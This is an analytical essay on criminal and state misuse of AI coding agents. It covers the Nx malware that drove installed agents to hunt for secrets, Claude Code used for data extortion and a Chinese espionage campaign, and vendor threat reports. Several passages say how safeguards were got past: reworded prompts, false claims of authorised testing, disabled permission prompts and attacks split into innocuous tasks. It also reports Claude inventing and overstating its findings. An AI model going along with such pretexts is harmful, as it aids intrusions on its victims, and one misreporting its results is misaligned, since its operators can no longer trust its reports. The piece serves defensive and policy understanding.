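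Refusals also depended on wording, and the attacker could change the wording within an hour. Paul McCarty, a security researcher whose tests appear in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), found that agents sometimes ignored their guardrails altogether. Gemini CLI's default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches, and if the harness enforces it, rewording the prompt won't help. (It may be the same restriction that Gupta's agent cited when it couldn't look for his missing files.)

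The malware would have done nearly as much damage without any agents. Wiz examined data from over 1,000 of the 1,700 users and found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that came from the agents' searches. Scaled up to all 1,700 users, that would be fewer than about 170, compared with more than 2,000 secrets in total. The malware's ordinary code collected the rest.

That ordinary code also made the next wave possible. The malware needed a GitHub token to upload what it stole, so every victim of the first wave had lost one, whether or not they had an agent installed. On August 28, attackers used the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in those repositories, 11,168 of which were still valid.

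A simple program that searches for file names could also have produced the list more reliably. Wiz thought the attacker gained flexibility and a better chance of avoiding detection, but also introduced more ways for the attack to fail. McCarty compared the method to "living off the land", the security term for attacks that use trusted tools already on a victim's computer. Security software may flag an unknown program that reads through a home directory, but a programmer's coding agent does that every day.

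### Who was in charge of the agent

An attacker chose the task in both cases, so neither was a mishap. Misuse is the closer fit, because the attacker intended the harm, although the attacker had no right to use the agent and its owner was the victim. The tampered Amazon Q extension was meant to submit the attacker's prompt as the user's own request, and the Nx malware did so. News reports called the Amazon Q case a prompt injection, but in an ordinary injection the agent comes across the instructions in material it is reading for its owner, as in a demonstration by the AI Now Institute where an agent found harmful instructions in a software library while working with the code.

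The label affects which defences can work. A model that prioritises its user's words over a document's will also prioritise the malware's, because they arrive as the user's. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the request will find a match, because the request itself is malicious. Permission prompts didn't help, since the malware started the agents with the prompts off. In the Antigravity case the owner had turned them off himself, but Nx victims who had carefully reviewed every command for months were no better protected than those who never had.

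None of the owners consented to the search. They had agreed to install an agent and, in most cases, Nx, but that hardly counts as accepting the risk, especially for people whose editor had downloaded Nx without asking.

Several other parties could have prevented the harm or reduced it:

- AWS could have given its build service a token that was unable to change the code. A closer review of the release might also have caught the altered packaging script.
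- Nx could have removed the faulty check from its old copies as well as the main one. It now requires a person to approve each release and no longer uses a stored npm token. Strumpflohner called it a critical mistake that access to the repository had been enough to publish.
- npm could have blocked the packages. They lacked the signed record of origin that came with Nx's recent genuine releases, but npm installed them anyway.
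- GitHub removed the first repositories quickly but left the stolen tokens working. Wiz found almost 90% of them still valid on the morning of August 28, more than a day later. After GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, around August 30, about 5% still worked. Doing this two days earlier would probably have prevented much of the second wave.

The labs had a smaller part in this, but they had built the option to run agents without approval. Some of the Claude searches failed because Claude Code required someone to accept that mode first, which the malware couldn't do. Requiring someone to accept it every time would stop more of these attacks, but it would also stop companies from running agents unattended.

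Malware running under a programmer's account can already read that programmer's files, so an agent on the same machine gives the attacker little extra access to the disk, but it may help considerably in other ways. An agent with connectors to a customer database or an email account can use them without the attacker having to find the passwords. It can also work out what an unfamiliar file is for, and its owner pays for the computing. The Nx attacker used almost none of this. A later attacker might ask for more than a list of files, and the agents of 2026 are considerably more capable.

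The attacker also doesn't need an account with the lab. Anthropic can close the account of a criminal who signs up for Claude Code, but in the Nx attack the accounts belonged to the victims.

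## Data extortion with Claude Code and the wider record of criminal misuse

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and extort them. The agent's own user directed the break-ins, so this was misuse rather than hijacking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in late August, labels the criminal GTG-2002 and counts at least 17 affected organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, threatening to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files as ordinary ransomware does.

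### What Claude Code did and what the criminal did

The criminal put the agent's standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads in every session. The file contained attack methods, rules for ranking targets and a false claim that the user was an authorised security tester. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a session, the criminal had also switched off the confirmations. Anthropic divides what followed into five phases.

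1. **Finding targets.** Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff connect to an office network from outside. It wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and type of equipment. The criminal had supplied the preferred methods and the ranking rules.
2. **Getting in.** Claude Code searched networks for the most valuable servers, including those that check everyone's passwords, and extracted several sets of logins. Anthropic also describes it as giving guidance in real time during this phase, which implies that the criminal was following along and taking some of the steps.
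3. **Avoiding detection.** Claude Code altered a publicly available tool for tunnelling into networks so that Windows' built-in antivirus program would miss it, then wrote a replacement from scratch. When the first attempts failed, it suggested other techniques. The criminal asked for the programs to be disguised as Microsoft's own.
4. **Taking and sorting the data.** Claude Code extracted social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents, and organised them by how they might earn money. In the reconstruction, the criminal had specified some of what to look for, such as financial systems and citizens' records.
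5. **Extortion.** Claude Code analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom. It wrote notes that quoted their budgets and staff numbers, named the regulators who might punish them and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individuals who appeared in it. Anthropic doesn't say who chose between the options. The criminal presumably dealt with any payments.

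Anthropic's report describes the AI's role in each phase but not the human's, so readers have to infer what the criminal did from passing remarks. Anthropic writes that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, went further in an interview with The Verge, excerpted by OODA Loop, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". The report supports the weaker claim that Claude Code did much of the technical work, following a list of methods and priorities from a person who kept making specific requests during the operation.

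All of this comes from Anthropic's account. The Japan Times, for instance, attributed its figures to Anthropic's report. Anthropic named no victims and didn't say whether anyone paid. Its staff created the session summary, CLAUDE.md file and ransom note in the report as simulations. The company shared technical details with partners but published no indicators of compromise for this case, the traces that outside defenders could have used to recognise the intrusions.

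Even the number 17 is less firm than it looks. The full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" that many organisations, whereas the company's shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), has the criminal targeting them. Neither wording establishes 17 successful thefts. Still, the operation itself seems very likely to have been real. Anthropic could read the accounts' activity, and it was admitting that its own safeguards had failed. (It was also telling the world that its product could do the work of a criminal team, which isn't entirely bad publicity.)

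Anthropic's investigators found the operation by looking for misuse, which the company calls ad hoc threat hunting. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier to detect this kind of activity.

### Doing the break-in or advising on it

The August report's first general finding is that criminals now use models to carry out sophisticated attacks as well as to get advice on them. It describes ten cases, and only GTG-2002 clearly involves an agent working inside victims' networks. In eight others, Claude supplied code, text, analysis or advice, and people did the rest. In the tenth, a North Korean group lost or abandoned its accounts before sending Claude any prompts.

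| Case | What Claude contributed | Who acted against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Scanning, stolen logins, data theft, ransom notes | Claude Code and the criminal |
| Campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Advice, code and analysis | The hackers |
| GTG-5004, a ransomware seller | Code for the ransomware | The seller's customers |
| North Korean IT workers | Job applications, interview answers, daily coding | The workers |
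| Shop for stolen credit cards | Code for the shop | The shop's operator and customers |
| Romance-scam bot | Emotionally persuasive messages | The scammers |

The most useful comparison is a nine-month campaign in which a Chinese group appears to have compromised major Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. The group used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, from choosing a target to causing damage. A model that only gives advice can therefore help with nearly every stage of a serious attack without touching the victim's network. An agent mainly saves the attacker the labour of running each command, reading the result and asking what to do next.

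Other criminals used Claude to make up for missing skill rather than to save labour. GTG-5004, based in Britain, sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 and, according to Anthropic, couldn't have written the encryption without help. The first known advertisement dates from January 17, 2025, more than a month before Claude Code came out, so Claude Code can't have written the first version. GTG-2002's case is harder to classify. The attack methods in CLAUDE.md suggest the attacker already knew a good deal about breaking into networks, yet Anthropic presents the case as evidence that traditional assumptions about attackers' skill no longer hold.

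The North Korean workers got jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, and their wages went to the regime. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with keeping a job, and the largest share, 61%, was ordinary work on the visible parts of websites. Nothing in a single request like this would justify a refusal. Only an investigation of the account could reveal who was asking and where the salary went, which is what made the use harmful.

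The operator of the stolen-card shop also used Claude Code, but to maintain a website, as a programmer would. Use of an agent product therefore doesn't show that an agent attacked anyone, which matters for misuse statistics because they usually record the product used.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Nobody has a random sample of criminals who use AI, which would help show how typical GTG-2002 was. The nearest substitute is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which three Anthropic employees analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had caught some of the accounts, and investigators had found others. The study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to the ATT&CK catalogue.

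This selection leaves out everyone who escaped detection, and probably many who did little. Someone who asks a chat model two questions about phishing gives an analyst almost nothing to classify, while a long session with a coding agent leaves a record of commands, files and results. In the study, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but the share among all criminals who use Claude could well be lower.

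The most common use, found in 69% of the accounts, was preparing for an attack by developing tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used the model to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network (lateral movement). Even if all 54 had used Claude Code, they would make up only about 8% of the roughly 666 accounts that did. Like the card shop's owner, most criminals with access to an agent apparently used it to write code. GTG-2002 was unusual in using its agent on live networks.

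#### How the study scored risk

Each account received a score from 0 to 100 with three components: the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The study adds the components, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them.

In an invented example, an account might get 25 points for clear criminal intent, 30 for working malware that Claude wrote, and none for impact, because nobody has found a victim. Adding the components gives 55, but multiplying them gives zero. Adding makes sense because Anthropic wants to notice the account's user before there is a victim, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed.

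Accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. This may partly reflect how the score is built, since it counts the model's contribution to the harm, and helping someone move through a victim's network increases that contribution. The person's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques used predicted risk no better. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used.

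#### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted attackers are becoming more numerous and more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Better detection can raise the share even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose that in each half-year 1,000 people misuse Claude in minor ways and 500 in serious ways, and that Anthropic at first catches 20% of each group. It bans 200 minor offenders and 100 serious ones, so a third of those banned are serious offenders. Then its detectors improve and catch 51% of serious offenders but still 20% of minor ones. It now bans 200 minor offenders and 255 serious ones, and the serious share rises to 56%.

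Something like this may well have happened, since Anthropic began building its classifier for operations like GTG-2002's around August 2025, close to the midpoint of the study. Closer monitoring can also raise an individual account's score, because investigators see more of what the person did and have more to count.

Detection probably doesn't account for the whole rise. In the example, Anthropic had to become about two and a half times as good at catching serious offenders and no better at catching the rest, which seems unlikely in one year. Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what people asked for. Requests that involved finding the user accounts on a network increased by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. But a detector designed to spot live intrusions would find more account searches and data theft,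 so better detection could also explain this change. Anthropic could test the two explanations by applying only its March 2025 detection methods to both halves.

There is less evidence that attackers are becoming more numerous. The published percentages are shares of the accounts that Anthropic banned and could describe in detail, so they could rise even if the number of attackers stayed the same or fell.

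#### Why the choice of product didn't predict risk

In the study, there was no statistically significant difference in risk scores among accounts that used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only agentic tools. This is surprising given GTG-2002, where the agent seemed to make a large difference.

Part of the explanation is that minor and serious offenders alike usually chose Claude Code. When four in five people use the same tool, its use does little to distinguish between them. Most offenders were also writing or hiding malware, and a chat model can produce the same code for a person to copy. Only about 166 accounts, split between the chat and programming interfaces, had not misused Claude Code. With a comparison group that small, a modest difference in risk could have gone unnoticed.

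Agents may still help attackers in ways the score wasn't designed to measure, such as saving them hours or letting one person handle more victims in a month. Those were the main advantages that Anthropic saw in GTG-2002's use of Claude Code. Guru and colleagues expect the important difference to lie in the software that attackers build around the model to link the stages of an attack. Someone who asks for a script and someone who connects the agent to a set of hacking tools and leaves it running can both appear in the data as Claude Code users.

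### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI drew a calmer conclusion from its own banned accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) reported no evidence that attackers had used new tactics or gained capabilities from OpenAI's models that they couldn't have found elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the announcement that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster.

One case OpenAI reported involved a Russian-speaking malware developer with several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that its models had not run any of the developer's tools, but that it couldn't verify what happened outside its platform.

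Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than their summaries suggest. GTG-2002 mostly used familiar methods, such as scanning for weak gateways, stealing passwords and altering a public tool, so OpenAI could have described that operation, too, as an old playbook. Anthropic's claim was that one person could now carry it out against many organisations in a short time, which can increase the harm even if the methods are not new.

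OpenAI's later reports give little indication of how common such operations are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers scams, social engineering and covert propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) covers an August disclosure about Russian propaganda, and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers an October disclosure about Russian and Iranian campaigns. None of these four disclosures centres on a break-in to a company's network, whereas Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, lists cyber operations first among its seven areas of harm. The reports don't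 show whether criminals preferred Claude Code for break-ins, OpenAI detected fewer of them, or OpenAI chose to publish other cases.

The February report does include a scam in which a model dealt with victims directly. A network that was probably in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. An automated chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and passed them on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. OpenAI estimated that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers themselves typed. (Some of them gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.)

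Google's assessment changed more over time. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report from the team that follows hacking groups, announced that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. Google (2025) was more cautious in its own summary and wrote that they were "experimenting". The report lists five malicious programs and classes two of them as experimental. The other three, which Google had seen in operations, are a mixed group:

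- FRUITSHELL contains text meant to get past AI-based security software. Google doesn't describe it as using a model to attack anyone.
- PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine, asks Qwen, an openly available model, for Windows commands that collect documents. A programmer could have written those commands into the malware in advance.
- QUIETVAULT, as Google describes it, closely matches the Nx malware, in which the agents' searches added little to the theft.

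These programs used models in a new way, but they don't show that the models made the attacks much more effective. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that neither state-backed hackers nor propagandists had achieved a breakthrough with AI. It found growing interest in agents among criminals and governments, but no evidence yet that either had used them in real attacks. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report on GTG-2002, published six months earlier. The most likely reason is that each company reports mainly on what it can observe, and Google had no access to Claude account records.

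The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw for which no fix exists) that the team believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google was highly confident that an AI model had been involved because the script had a textbook style, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It did not think the model was Gemini. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them in time.

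The May report also describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running map of possible weak points and chose which scanning tool to use next. Google concluded that the model was "no longer merely a passive advisor", nearly nine months after Anthropic had made the same point. Google described only reconnaissance and the testing of weaknesses, whereas GTG-2002's agent also took data and wrote the ransom notes. The most common malicious use Google saw in May 2026 was still research and troubleshooting, which is also the most common use among ordinary users.

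## The espionage campaign of September 2025 and how autonomous it was

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. In the GTG-2002 extortion case a few months earlier, a criminal had kept directing the agent while it worked. Anthropic said that in this campaign, people stepped in at only a few points and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Most of the debate about the case is over what that percentage means.

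Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

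The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports "as many as four" successful intrusions, some of which yielded sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that none of them hit the US government, but wouldn't say whether the group had tried. Some retellings counted targets as victims. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful accounts, opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

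On December 17, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to two House subcommittees. He stated that one of Anthropic's automated detectors prompted the investigation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity, according to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

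### The evidence for a Chinese state group

Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence". Graham said this was because the group had reached its Claude accounts through an elaborate network for disguising its location, its targets matched known Chinese interests, and its members kept Chinese office hours, breaking for lunch and taking national holidays off. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour also overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

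Activity during Chinese office hours is weak evidence on its own, because several other countries share China's time zone and another group could imitate the schedule by taking weekends off. Evidence of overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger, but Anthropic published none, so the public has to take most of the attribution on trust. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China, and the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that the foreign ministry complained of accusations without evidence. China would presumably deny the campaign whether or not it was responsible.

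Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker watches for misuse when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be detected, to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation, which Graham gave to Congress, is that Claude was better at the job. He credited that advantage to American restrictions on chip exports, which Anthropic supports. Later cases also make the choice look less strange, because other groups took the same risk of detection. By September 2026, Anthropic had banned accounts belonging to a Russian espionage group and to Chinese-speaking operators in Hunan province.

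### How the framework divided the work

The group wrote a framework that ran many instances of Claude Code and coordinated their work. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances. MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools, gave the instances access to a browser and to open-source security programs of the kind companies use to test their own defences. The framework stored the results and used them to set the next jobs, so an operation could continue over several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

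Splitting the work let the group attack several targets at once and hid the purpose. A small job given to one instance looked like a request that an honest security tester might make. The operators strengthened this impression by claiming to work for a legitimate security company running defensive tests. According to Graham, they also spread the jobs over many accounts, so the malicious pattern became visible only when investigators connected the jobs.

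Anthropic describes how the attack was managed in two ways. In one passage, Claude is the "orchestration system" that breaks the attack into tasks. In another, Claude is the "execution engine", while the framework's own logic keeps track of the attack and moves it from phase to phase. Both may be partly true, if Claude planned the details within stages that ordinary software had fixed. But if the software always moved from scanning to testing because the group had programmed it to, neither a person nor Claude chose that step during the attack. Part of what looks like Claude's autonomy would then be the group's advance planning.

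Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Almost nothing | Picked the organisation and presented the work as a defensive test |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weak points | Reviewed the results |
| 3. Finding a way in | Wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness, then wrote up its findings | Approved the break-in |
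| 4. Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised their use, at least on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the systems, logins and stolen data | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

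In a shorter post with the same title as its full report, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, applied this figure to the whole operation, writing in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that the operators intervened only four to six times in total. But in the full report, operators begin "campaigns" by entering a target, which suggests four to six decisions for each organisation attacked, or 120 to 180 for 30 targets. The real total was probably lower, since most of the attacks failed and many wouldn't have reached the later approvals, but it was surely far more than six.

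### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic has used the 80 to 90 percent figure to describe different things. The full report says Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work", while people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the "total effort". The shorter post says AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Graham applied the figure to campaign tasks in his written statement, and to work that had previously required humans in his spoken testimony.

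These descriptions of Claude's share measure different things. "Total effort" should include strategy, which "tactical work" excludes by definition. Claude's share of tasks depends on how finely they are divided, and it grows if ten password checks count as ten tasks instead of one. If the comparison is with work that once required people, Claude's share shouldn't include the scanning that ordinary programs have done for decades.

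Anthropic cites the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but hasn't published how it calculated a percentage from them. Klein and Graham have also said that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. The two estimates may well be one judgement expressed in two ways. If one manager directs ten people, the ten make up 91% of the staff, which is almost the same as Anthropic's percentage. Graham called the team estimate preliminary and offered the percentage as an illustration of it.

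Two timed examples in Anthropic's full report come closest to a calculation of how autonomous the campaign was. In the first, Claude maps a target, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it, breaks in and looks around inside. In the second, it logs in to a database with stolen credentials, extracts account details, creates a hidden account for later access and sorts the stolen data. In both, the operator only reviews the findings and gives approval.

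| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Smallest human share | Largest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 of 242 minutes, or 0.8% | 10 of 70 minutes, or 14.3% |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 of 365 minutes, or 1.4% | 20 of 140 minutes, or 14.3% |

The extremes combine the quickest review with the slowest run, or the reverse. If short runs went with short reviews and long runs with long ones, the human share was only about 3% to 5%. The examples therefore suggest that Claude did about 95% or more of the work, which is higher than Anthropic's own headline figure. For people to supply 10 to 20 percent of the time, a four-hour run would need 27 to 60 minutes of human work, not ten. Either the operators did a good deal that the examples don't show, or Anthropic was measuring something other than time. (Time is a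 poor measure in any case, since an hour that Claude spends waiting for a scan to finish counts as much as an hour of analysis.)

The examples leave out some human work, since they start after the operators have chosen the target. They also seem to omit some of the checking. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude listed a target's systems and then waited for a person to review the list before testing them, but in the first timed example the operator does nothing until the code for the break-in is ready.

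The largest omission is the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the entire system and "human intensive". Suppose that three people spent a month on it, or 480 hours in all, and that each of the 30 targets then took ten hours of Claude's time and one hour of an operator's (all invented figures). Claude would account for 300 of the 330 hours spent on the attacks, or 91%, but only 37% of the 810 hours spent in total. If the group had attacked 300 organisations with the same framework, Claude's share of the total would have been 79%. A figure of 80 to 90% can therefore be right for a single attack but understate the human effort behind the whole operation, though the gap shrinks as the group reuses the framework.

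### Choosing steps and choosing aims

Even an accurate percentage would describe only one kind of autonomy, freedom in how to carry out the work, and Claude had a lot of it. It decided which services to examine, which stolen login to try on which system, and which records looked valuable. But in Anthropic's account, it never picked a victim, decided that anyone should be spied on, or continued after an operator told it to stop. Klein described the operators' part to The Wall Street Journal as telling Claude whether to continue and sometimes asking if it was sure.

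The share of the work that Claude did has no bearing on who chose the campaign's purpose. GTG-1002's framework could have automated 99% of the steps, and let Claude decide how to carry them out, without giving it any say in that purpose.

Sorting stolen data by intelligence value comes closer to the boundary, because it requires an idea of what a spy agency wants. It is still a judgement made for someone else's purpose. Claude may not even have had that purpose in its input, since the operators had presented the work as a defensive test. (Whether any of the 2025 cases is evidence of AI systems with goals of their own is a matter for the next section.)

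Graham told Congress that the attack "fundamentally required" a human operator at various points. The approval steps show that the operators kept control, but they don't show that Claude would have failed without the operators. A state agency has good reasons to want a person to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry, however capable its software is.

Graham called the campaign "largely autonomous", while the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the announcement that invited him to testify, uses "partially autonomous". The committee was relying on Anthropic's report, so its wording isn't an independent assessment. It is probably the better description of the whole operation, though Graham's fits the technical steps.

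### Claude's errors and the request rate

Claude's mistakes are better evidence of what it couldn't do. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein gave the example of Claude claiming access to an internal system it hadn't entered. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to validate every result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

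It is hard to see how an operator could carefully validate everything in Anthropic's timed examples, where they review up to six hours of work in at most 20 minutes. Some checks may have been quick, since a false password fails as soon as someone tries it. But recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes knowledge and time. Anthropic's estimate that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the work may include this checking, but the company doesn't say.

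Anthropic's shorter post originally misstated the rate of Claude's requests as thousands per second. On November 14, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is a rate roughly a thousand times lower. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests take about 28 minutes. Ten copies of Claude Code that each made a request every three seconds would exceed that rate, so a software company could reach it in ordinary use.

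Lee repeated the wrong figure after the December hearing, even though it had already been corrected. He used it to argue that attacks now move too fast for information sharing between human defenders to be enough.

The full report treats the pace of the operation as proof that the AI was working autonomously. Several requests per second rule out a person typing or approving each one. That pace doesn't establish whether Claude or the group's software decided what came next, since a simple script can send requests just as quickly. Anthropic's other argument is that Claude took in far more data than it put out, which the company reads as a sign of independent analysis. But a person who gives a chat model a huge file and asks for a one-page summary produces the same pattern.

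### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The Stack quoted a specialist known as djnn, who listed what such a report would normally contain, including internet addresses, file fingerprints and the names of the tools. Klein replied that Anthropic hadn't wanted to publish indicators, but had shared them privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other frontier labs.

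The reply shows that some defenders got help, but anyone without such an agreement still couldn't check their own network or Anthropic's account. Publishing more was possible, as the security firm Volexity had shown in October 2025 when it released indicators with its report on another group, which it linked to China. Volexity saw the attacks from the outside and had to infer that a language model was involved, partly from nonsensical decisions that a person was unlikely to make. Anthropic could read what the model did, but it published nothing that would let outsiders connect those records to an actual intrusion.

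Beaumont also complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic doesn't dispute the first part. Its report emphasises that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new technique. The disagreement is about whether that makes the case unimportant. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos, who thought that an agent had replaced the person who normally operates the tools. In his view, defenders had nothing new to defend against, but much less time to notice an attack.

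Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, argues in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. If she is right, Claude may have done 90% of the work but added little, because existing tools could have done most of it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but also wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools.

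Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison. An agent should have some advantage, since a script handles only the situations its author foresaw, whereas Claude reportedly wrote code to suit whatever weakness it found, but the size of that advantage is unknown. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* notes that software like Hexstrike, a public package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, still needs a lot of human expertise.

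Sceptics also pointed to the small number of successes. Four intrusions out of 30 targets would be a success rate of about 13%. Nobody knows how many of the same organisations ten human hackers would have got into, so it's hard to call that low. The rate may also matter little to the attacker. If an operator spent half an hour on each target, the four intrusions took 15 hours in total, or less than four hours each, not counting the time spent building the framework. Seun Ajao, an AI lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the story was likely overstated but counted the low success rate among the details that "ring true". Anthropic had disclosed it without being pressed, and a company inventing a frightening story might have chosen a more impressive number.

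Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude would have cooperated at all. He asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Tentler misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it fulfilled correctly, and the attackers got nonsense too. Klein said Claude cooperated because the attackers pretended to be legitimate security testers and split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

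Anthropic did not publish how often Claude refused GTG-1002's requests, which makes Tentler's doubt harder to dismiss. In the Nx attack, Claude had refused almost a quarter of the time. GTG-1002 had many accounts and could reword a request until one version worked, while an honest user who is refused may just give up. That could explain much of the difference in their experience, even if GTG-1002 had no special trick.

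The most hostile criticism concerned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a marketing stunt.

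Anthropic had something to gain. In the report, the company advises security teams to use AI for defence, a service it sells, and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. Graham used his testimony to argue for government testing of models, transparency rules for the largest developers, and controls on chip exports to China. None of these would ban open models, but testing and transparency rules could burden a large developer like Meta, LeCun's employer, so Meta had an interest in the argument too.

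Anthropic's record also gives reason to discount its more dramatic language. The Stack recalled that in 2024 the company's security chief claimed its Opus model could find complex security flaws, then retreated when a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a flaw and its fix. In August 2025 Klein had described Claude as carrying out GTG-2002's operation "end-to-end", but in November Anthropic said humans had been "very much in the loop" in that case, which made the September campaign look like a bigger step.

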